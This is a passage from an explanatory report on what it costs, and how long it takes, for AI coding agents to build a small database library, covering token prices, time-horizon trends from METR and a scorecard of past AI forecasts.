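| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1,203 | $170 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $1,924 | $134 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $962 | $90 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $481 | $45 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $481 | $44 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak hours | $72 | $4 |

These figures compare only prices. A weaker model might need many more tokens to finish the same work, or might never finish it. The GPT-6.1 Sol figure assumes that no request exceeds 272,000 tokens, above which the price goes up.

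The cache expires after five minutes without a request, which can happen during a long test. For an Opus 5.5 session of 200,000 tokens, reading the tokens from the cache costs 4 cents, while storing them again after it expires costs a dollar. Lawson's two-minute test suite fits within the limit, but a 50-minute series of simulated power cuts doesn't. Anthropic also offers one-hour storage, at $8 per million tokens for Opus 5.5.

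### Subscriptions and their limits

Lawson's $7 was a share of his subscription rather than a list price, and the two can differ. In his later framework benchmark, the median cost of building each small app was between $2.67 and $4.97 at list prices, and each app used about 4 to 10 million tokens. All 60 runs would have cost roughly $210 at list prices, but Lawson made them on a plan that costs $100 a month. In January, Willison reported that Simon P. Couch, a heavy user of Claude Code, estimated his own use at $15 to $20 a day at list prices. Over 20 working days, that comes to $300 to $400.

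A subscriber could still miss the deadline, because Anthropic limits use over each five hours as well as each week. An eight-hour run that uses up its five-hour allowance in the third hour has to wait or switch to paid credits. Verified accounts on Ultra, the most expensive individual plan, have no five-hour limit, but Fable can use only half of the weekly allowance on Max and Ultra. Someone who needs the library by evening should budget for list prices, even if a subscription usually covers the work.

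### Is a finished task getting cheaper?

The price per token has dropped quickly. The run in the table would have cost $510 at Opus 4.1's prices and costs $90 at Opus 5.5's. But newer models attempt longer tasks and use more tokens on them, so the cost of the hardest tasks a model can finish could still be rising.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord calculated an hourly cost for AI models that could be compared with a human's wage. He took the cost of a task at each model's time horizon and divided it by the task's length. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

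At its most economical task length, each model cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour. The hourly cost rose steeply as tasks approached a model's limit. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per task. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit, nearly three times the human rate.

Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising, and worries that record time horizons may be achievable but not affordable. His data covered only a handful of models, and he suspects METR's figures for OpenAI's reasoning models were several times too high.

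The gotree run was far cheaper than Ord's pattern might suggest. It cost $251 for work that would take a person 80 to 680 hours, or $0.37 to $3.14 for each hour a person would need. The run used a newer model, and the agent could run tests to find and correct its mistakes. The price of a well-specified library that an agent can already build has almost certainly fallen. Ord's warning applies more to tasks at the edge of what agents can do, like the MirrorCode program that took an agent 19 days and cost $2,600.

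The 2026 forum post *agent economics a botec on feasibility* makes a more pessimistic argument based on Ord's work on reliability. If an agent's chance of success halves with every *h* hours a task would take a human, a *t*-hour task needs 2^(*t*/*h*) attempts on average. The agent's cost per success then grows exponentially with the length of the task, while a human's cost grows linearly.

Suppose each attempt costs $1 for every hour the task would take a human, and an engineer costs $120 an hour. The agent is cheaper until it needs 120 attempts, which happens at *t* ≈ 6.9*h*. Halving the agent's price raises this limit only to 7.9*h*, but doubling *h* doubles it. According to the post, reliability therefore matters far more than price.

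This model assumes that a failure wastes the whole attempt. But an agent building IndexedDB can fix the cursor when a cursor test fails and keep the rest of the library. The argument is stronger for faults that the tests miss, but then the owner doesn't know that another attempt is necessary.

### Does the work fit into eight hours?

The run in the table produced 1.5 million output tokens in eight hours, an average of 52 a second including pauses for tests. Anthropic sells a fast mode that generates output up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price. If the model spent six hours writing and two waiting for tests and other commands, fast mode could shorten the run to about 4.4 hours. The Opus 5.5 bill would rise from $90 to $180.

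Testing can take up much of the day. Running the whole suite after each of 200 changes would take seven hours with the library Lawson's agent wrote, or 2.7 hours at fake-indexeddb's speed. The agent kept a list of results, which made most of those reruns unnecessary.

Crashes can also add hours. If the loop stops at 1 a.m. and nobody restarts it until 7, the build loses six hours. Even runs that don't crash vary a lot. In Lawson's framework benchmark, the five runs that used no framework had a median time of 10.1 minutes, and the slowest took 18.6. If library builds varied as much, an agent that usually needs five hours would sometimes need more than nine. Long runs probably vary less, because quick progress in one part can offset delays in another.

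### Do parallel agents save time?

Splitting the work among several agents may help meet a deadline. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* with three agents that can start helpers, called sub-agents, whenever they choose. The three were Codex, running GPT-5.4; Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5; and Kimi Code, running Kimi K3. Each attempted 354 tasks from five benchmarks, once with sub-agents allowed and once without. The 2,124 runs cost $20,780.

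Runs took longer on average with sub-agents in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark. The exception was Kimi Code on ProgramBench, where the difference was 0.2 minutes. Token use rose to between 1.41 and 3.31 times the single-agent level, depending on the agent.

NL2Repo-Bench is the benchmark most like building IndexedDB because it provides written specifications. The table shows results on 26 tasks sampled from it, first without sub-agents and then with them.

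| Agent | Tasks solved | Average time | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 9 → 15 | 9.4 → 9.9 min | 2.9 → 8.0 million |
| Claude Code | 15 → 17 | 34.3 → 39.0 min | 6.5 → 8.6 million |
| Kimi Code | 15 → 12 | 18.4 → 24.4 min | 2.2 → 2.7 million |

With sub-agents, Codex solved many more tasks in almost the same time, but each agent tried each task only once in each mode, so some of the difference could be luck. Sub-agents helped most on the benchmark with the largest projects, where all three agents passed more tests. Sub-agents did not help on small bug fixes, where Claude Code's success rate dropped from 83% to 59%.

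The researchers read all 1,062 runs that allowed sub-agents and found coordination failures in 650. In one, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a tool for biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes, it divided 22 commands among 20 sub-agents and waited for all of them, wrongly assuming they had two hours. Only two had reported back when time ran out. The main agent never tested the combined program, which passed 92 of 440 tests.

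A third of the failures involved shared files or settings. Sub-agents overwrote each other's code, and two of them kept deleting and recreating the same temporary folder. In other runs, no sub-agent was assigned to write an essential part. Kimi Code once started 17 sub-agents to study a program, assigned none to build the replacement, and ended without a working one.

Parallel work sometimes saved time. Of the 366 cases that an agent solved both with and without sub-agents, 46 were at least 20% faster with them. In one of the best examples, the main agent wrote the core of a text-extraction library while eight sub-agents handled supporting files and checks. The time fell from 734 seconds to 468.

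How much time parallel agents can save also depends on how much of the work can be divided. If half of an eight-hour build must happen in sequence and eight agents share the other half equally, the build takes 4 + 4 ÷ 8 = 4.5 hours. Adding more agents could shorten it further, but not below four hours.

In an IndexedDB library, the cursors, indexes and transaction scheduler depend on each other, so one agent should probably write them all. Other agents could write the crash tests, fuzz the code and review it in separate copies of the project. In the study by Li and colleagues, sub-agents helped in part by checking work independently, which would improve the library even if it saved no time.

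Newer models may coordinate better. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model managed hundreds of sub-agents, and sometimes more than a thousand, in the company's tests. The page doesn't report whether they finished sooner than a single agent would have.

### A budget for a small library

The table below is a rough budget for a library of about 4,400 lines, using list prices and one eight-hour day. The middle limit is close to an engineer's daily pay at $120 an hour, and the generous limit is near the top of the human cost range based on gotree. The repair hours are guesses based on the estimates in the previous section.

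| Limit on model use | What it can buy | Repair before publishing as a package | Repair before trusting it with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight: $100 | One Opus 5.5 run | 8–16 hours | 40 hours or more |
| Middling: $1,000 | Up to five builds, plus separate agents for review, fuzzing and crash tests | 3–8 hours | 30–40 hours |
| Generous: $20,000 | More than 200 runs, many more than one person could compare | 3–8 hours | 30–40 hours |

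The tight limit does not allow a second attempt. It also rules out heavy use of sub-agents, which could raise the $90 bill to $127–$298 if token use rose as it did in the study.

The total cost is the model bill plus $120 for each hour of human repair. Moving from the tight limit to the middle one adds $900 to the model bill, which saves money overall if it cuts repair by more than 7.5 hours. For example, $100 of model use and 16 hours of repair cost $2,020, while $1,000 of model use and 4 hours of repair cost $1,480.

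The mid-range budget could also improve the odds of getting a library that passes every hidden test. If each of five builds independently has a 60% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. The real chance is lower, because copies of the same model tend to get the same rules wrong. Someone also has to identify the successful build.

The generous limit adds little within a single day, because extra agents don't make the person who reviews the storage code read any faster.

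## What do trends and past forecasts say about the date?

The hours a person would need to build a library can also help predict when an agent will be able to build it. METR's time horizons measure a model's ability in human hours, and they have grown steadily enough for forecasters to extend the trend to longer tasks. For a library that would take a person 120 hours, the trend gives a date in mid-2027, but Lawson's agent built one in January 2026.

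### How METR measures a time horizon

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes how researchers measure a model's time horizon. They record how long human experts take on a range of tasks, then estimate the model's chance of success at each task length. The time horizon is the length at which that chance falls to a chosen level, usually 50% or 80%.

In Filan's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein gives examples of the tasks. One of the shortest is picking the file most likely to contain a password, which GPT-2 could do in 2019. A medium task is writing 20 or 30 lines of code that process a small table of data. One of the longest in the original set is repairing a neural network after someone has scrambled part of it, which takes a machine-learning engineer about eight hours.

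METR times people with suitable skills and counts only their successful attempts. It combines the times with a geometric mean, so one very slow person doesn't distort the result. If one engineer takes an hour and another takes four, the ordinary average is 2.5 hours, but the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.

The success curve is logistic, which means that each time a task gets longer by some factor, the odds of success shrink by a fixed factor. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, so the curve through both points is

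odds of success = (289 ÷ task length in minutes)^0.585.

For a one-hour task, the odds are about 2.5 to 1, a 71% chance. For a 120-hour task, the chance is about 13%.

### The November 2026 update

In METR's latest figures, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success. That is about three and a half eight-hour days, though Faisal (2026) calls it about a working week in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

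The models did worse on work that needed judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it.

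Choosing the crash and upgrade tests for a database takes a similar kind of judgment.

METR's time-horizon estimates for recent models are uncertain. As of January, METR (2026) had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and had estimated the rest. METR first put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at 14.5 hours, then corrected it to about 12 hours after finding a bug in its calculation. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 5 to 66 hours. In April, Lee (2026) wrote in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

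ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

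Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling, so the unevenness is less of a problem for extending the trend from 27 hours.

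Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues, more fundamentally, that the benchmark reveals almost nothing of substance, because METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people on unrealistic tasks. METR concedes that its tasks are unrealistic in some ways: they are scored automatically, few of them penalize a mistake, and nobody else is changing the code at the same time. An IndexedDB library is also scored automatically, so that difference matters little here. But one wrong write can destroy a user's data, and METR's tasks rarely involve a comparable risk.

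### From 27 hours to 120

The upper half of the range scaled from Epoch AI's gotree estimate is about 100 to 187 hours, so 120 is a reasonable round figure for the library. Reaching it from 27 hours takes

log₂(120 ÷ 27) ≈ 2.2 doublings,

and 2.2 × 3.6 ≈ 8 months. The table starts in November 2026 and applies the same calculation to other estimates of the human effort.

| Human hours for the library | Doublings needed | Date at 50% success |
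|---|---|---|
| 22 (bottom of the gotree range) | None | Already reached |
| 120 | 2.2 | July 2027 |
| 187 (top of the gotree range) | 2.8 | September 2027 |
| 1,730 (COCOMO) | 6.0 | September 2028 |

Even a large disagreement about how long the task takes a human moves the date only moderately, because on this trend agents can do tasks ten times as long just one year later. If the 27-hour estimate is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the July date moves about four months earlier or later.

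Requiring a higher success rate changes the date more. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5 horizons of 25 minutes at 80% and 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about a fifth. If the ratio for today's best models is between a tenth and a fifth, the 80% horizon would reach 120 hours between March and July 2028.

The choice of trend also affects the forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, projected Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours to the end of 2026. She got 16 hours using the doubling time for 2019 to 2025, 43 hours using the faster doubling time since 2024, and 54 hours using the one for 2025 alone.

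The measured 27 hours is also well below the roughly 50 hours that a 3.6-month doubling time would have produced from Opus 4.5's score a year earlier. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, which probably explains most of the difference. Forecasters therefore can't safely extrapolate from scores on the old tasks to scores on the new ones.

If growth returned to its earlier pace of one doubling every seven months, the July 2027 date would move to about February 2028. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted such a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. The post estimated growth at the time to be tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. METR's November figure is the same, so the slowdown hasn't appeared yet.

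### How a five-hour model built IndexedDB

By the curve above, Opus 4.5 had about a 13% chance of completing a 120-hour task. Lawson may have been lucky, and people rarely write about failed attempts. But luck can't explain every case. Opus 4.7 rebuilt almost all of gotree, and Cotra pointed out that agents had already produced a browser and a C compiler that would take people weeks or months. She thought agents already had a horizon of over 100 hours on a few extremely well-specified tasks, much longer than their horizon on METR's tasks.

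Some of the puzzle comes from the definition of success. Lawson's build is surprising only if a build can fail some tests and still count as a success. It failed 374 of 1,653 tests, so METR would have scored it as a failure if the task required the whole suite to pass. The curve predicts that result for most attempts.

The tests explain much of the rest, because they let the agent treat a long task as many short ones. Suppose the 120 hours consist of 267 steps of 27 minutes each, and Opus 4.5 gets each step right 80% of the time. If it can't detect mistakes, its chance of getting all 267 steps right is 0.8²⁶⁷, which is practically zero. If tests catch every mistake and the agent retries, it finishes after about 330 attempts on average. With a limit of three tries per step, it would still get all but about two steps right.

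Lawson's prompt set up the work in almost this way, with one or two tests per task. Real steps are less independent, since a change to the transaction scheduler can break cursors that worked an hour earlier. But rerunning old tests catches many of those faults too.

Cotra suspects that many software projects lasting months are bundles of tasks lasting a few weeks each, just as an exam that takes a person 83 hours might consist of 10,000 thirty-second arithmetic questions. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on projects of any size. She doubts that this fully works, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. For IndexedDB, W3C and the browser makers had already done most of the dividing.

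Opus 4.5's familiarity with this kind of task probably helped too. METR's human times come from people with the right skills but no special knowledge of the task, while Opus 4.5 had very likely seen several IndexedDB implementations in training. If that knowledge reduced the job from 120 hours to the equivalent of 12, its chance of success on the curve would be 37% instead of 13%. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

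The July 2027 date is therefore too late for a loose version of IndexedDB, which an agent has already built. It is a better estimate for the unfamiliar database with private rules and hidden tests, where the agent could recall less and would get less feedback.

### What agents finish at OpenAI and Google

Benchmarks may still overstate what agents can do, and companies' records of their own work are a useful check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often agents completed research tasks at the company without human help.

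| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 43% at building research infrastructure, and only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The same article notes that seemingly finished work can need substantial human correction.

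In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from such data that the famous charts are badly misleading. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He estimates that the horizon in the original AI 2027 scenario, a widely read 2025 story about AI taking over AI research, was more than 100 times too high.

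The 33-fold gap is partly due to what he compares. His benchmark figure of almost nine hours is a projection from a general index of AI ability. METR measured a horizon of 27 hours at 50% success. If the 80% horizon is a tenth to a fifth of that, it is 2.7 to 5.4 hours, or 10 to 20 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

Much of the remaining gap could come from how each side counts human time. METR uses a generally skilled programmer who is new to the task, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. A two-hour task by METR's measure could then take an OpenAI researcher 12 minutes. But ten is the top of the estimated range, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

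People who trust the trend can also argue that exponential growth soon makes up for a constant gap. Making up for a 100-fold gap takes about seven doublings, or two years at METR's pace. Naam answers that the gap isn't constant, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

A rough check is to treat each of OpenAI's two bands as a task at its midpoint and join them with a METR-style curve for each month. This puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months, which is slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon on the same curves rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures lie far outside the two bands, so they could easily be wrong, but they are consistent with Naam's view that agents are becoming able to do longer tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at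 short ones.

Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate. Most research at OpenAI also doesn't come with a 1,653-test suite. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in Newsroom America, wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

OpenAI's data is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can write the main parts of IndexedDB, but a better guide to whether it can do the work that follows. That work includes fitting the library into a company's existing systems and finding storage faults that no test covers. Both tasks resemble writing the code that agents got right 25% of the time much more than they resemble passing more conformance tests.

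### Forecasts about what agents would build

In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, more than 2,700 AI researchers together gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 an AI system would build a payment-processing website from scratch without human help. Agents now build much larger programs, so they can almost certainly build a working site like this. In that sense the researchers were too cautious, though an event that happens early doesn't prove a 50% forecast wrong. The site might still be unsafe to use with real money, as the leaked login sessions in vinext suggest.

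In January 2026, Willison predicted that by 2029 somebody would have built a full web browser mostly with AI assistance. Cursor announced FastRender the same month. Willison was about three years too cautious if a demonstration that displays ordinary pages counts as a full browser. The forecast is still open if the browser has to be good enough for daily use, because neither FastRender nor the rival browser built with one agent came close to that.

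The bet between Marcus and Brundage has a year to run. One item requires an AI to reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The closest example may be Lao and Trummer's query engine, which has about 33,000 lines, not counting its specifications and proofs. But the proofs cover only reading data, and one engine doesn't show that an AI can do this reliably. Marcus could win this item even if agents write huge programs, because the code must also be free of bugs.

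Grugett's market on small features required an agent to turn his one-paragraph description of a change into code that he could merge after a few comments, all within 30 minutes and "fairly reliably." When he wrote the question in 2024, he had just tried this and failed. By July 2025, traders had posted several real examples, including a change of about 200 lines across nine files for deleting spam comments.

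Grugett settled the market as yes after a single test, which can't show reliability. One trader objected that the feature he chose was more like a code snippet, and Grugett agreed that he could also have defended a no. The price had been around 80% shortly before, so traders expected a yes but underestimated either the agents or his leniency.

### Forecasts about the pace of progress

On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. After seeing Opus 4.6's result, she decided she had been much too conservative, and within two months she was guessing more than 100 hours. In November, METR measured 27 hours, which is close to her original forecast and far below her revised one. But the new tasks are harder than the ones she had in mind, so her revised forecast may still be more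 accurate for the old set.

In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that METR's trend implied horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80% by the end of 2026. The measured 50% horizon has already reached 27 hours. He also expected that by early 2027, agents would succeed more often than not at an AI company's internal engineering tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day.

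OpenAI's 35% success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks is below that level, but early 2027 hasn't arrived. The odds of success in that band rose 3.6-fold in seven months. At the same rate, the success rate would reach 50% around the end of January, so his forecast could prove almost exactly right. He suggested halving a benchmark horizon to estimate the horizon for company work, which would give 13.5 hours today. OpenAI's data points to about two hours, although the company's estimates of human time may assume more familiarity with the code than his do.

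Greenblatt's article tested Anthropic's statement that "powerful AI," at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. He gave this a 6% chance. On that timeline, he reasoned, agents would usually complete enormous, easily checked projects by October or November 2026, such as rewriting the Rust compiler in C with similar performance. Nobody has published anything close to that. Anthropic's C compiler was much slower than GCC, and no model solved MirrorCode's largest programs at launch. Although the milestone was Greenblatt's reconstruction and not Anthropic's own prediction, missing it suggests that Anthropic's date was too early.

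In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 large language models would have plateaued, and AI would not outperform most coders or substantially speed up software projects. Lunt argued that models are good at "shallow" thinking, such as recall and step-by-step logic, but can't make the new connections that "deep" thinking requires.

The predicted plateau hasn't happened, and the best models now usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimization tasks. Translating Bun's half a million lines in 11 days was clearly a substantial speed-up for one project. Lunt was right, however, that agents would stay on task much longer when the work was well specified, and the results on judgment tasks fit the distinction between shallow and deep thinking reasonably well. The prediction was too pessimistic about ordinary coding but could still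 hold for unusual and inventive work.

### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, has moved its dates in both directions. The original forecast assumed that AI would become a superhuman coder in March 2027. By August 2025, readers in a thread started by tdo were comparing the scenario with real results. One pointed out that the scenario's chart put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Another found that SWE-bench scores were ten points behind schedule.

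The reader was right to doubt the forecast for 2025, when Opus 4.5 reached only 27 minutes. But Naam reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, so the forecast was wrong by only a few months.

Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, once expected a superhuman AI researcher, a system that can take over AI research, in about 2030. In November 2026 he moved that estimate to 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects the project's announcements. The project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all." The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

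The main reason was another METR study, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also by Mowshowitz, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so he seems to have been too cautious.

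There are good reasons not to move a forecast by three years because of one study. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence before publication, saying it could help competitors. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Mowshowitz expects rapid progress but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%.

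The new dates affect the forecast for a database library mainly by changing the doubling time. If AI research sped up enough to halve the doubling time to 1.8 months, a 120-hour horizon would arrive in about four months instead of eight. That difference matters less than the uncertainty about whether a database that passes its tests is safe.

### Who erred, and which forecasts nobody can score

| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
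|---|---|---|---|
| Payment site, AI Impacts survey | 2023 | 2028, at 50% | Probably too cautious |
| Small features, Grugett's market | 2024 | July 2025 | Settled as yes, on one test |
| 10,000 bug-free lines, Marcus and Brundage | December 2024 | End of 2027 | Open |
| No substantial speed-up, Lunt | 2025 | End of 2027 | Open, but looks too pessimistic |
| Superhuman coder, AI Futures Project | 2025 | March 2027 | Open |
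| 16-hour horizon, Redwood Research | November 2025 | End of 2026 | Too cautious |
| Day-long company tasks, Redwood Research | November 2025 | Early 2027 | Open, and roughly on course |
| 24-hour horizon, Cotra | January 2026 | End of 2026 | Close |
| Horizon above 100 hours, Cotra | Early 2026 | End of 2026 | Probably too high |
| AI-built browser, Willison | January 2026 | 2029 | Too cautious for a demonstration, open for a finished product |

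Agents mostly produced impressive programs and scored well on checkable tasks sooner than forecasters expected. The clearest overestimates were about broader claims, such as fully automated engineering by the end of 2026. These forecasts are few and weren't randomly sampled, and people remember surprising forecasts better than dull ones. Still, they give a reason to expect loose versions of a claim to come true early and strict versions to take longer than enthusiasts think.

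Forecast results often depended on wording. Different readings of "small feature," "full web browser" or "substantially speed up" can change a yes to a no, even if what agents can do stays the same. Lunt also predicted that, at the end of 2027, Lunt would believe AI made one programmer less than 25% more productive, which only Lunt can confirm. Lunt's claim that nobody will be making 2025-quality games in a single month by July 2027 is easier to check because it specifies a date and a product, though people could still disagree about the quality.

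A forecast with specific numbers can still become hard to score if its benchmark changes. Cotra named a benchmark, a success rate and a date, and METR then replaced many of the benchmark's tasks. A forecast about a database library would be easier to score later if forecasters named a fixed version of the test suite, kept a copy of the hidden tests, and stated in advance who would judge the crash results.
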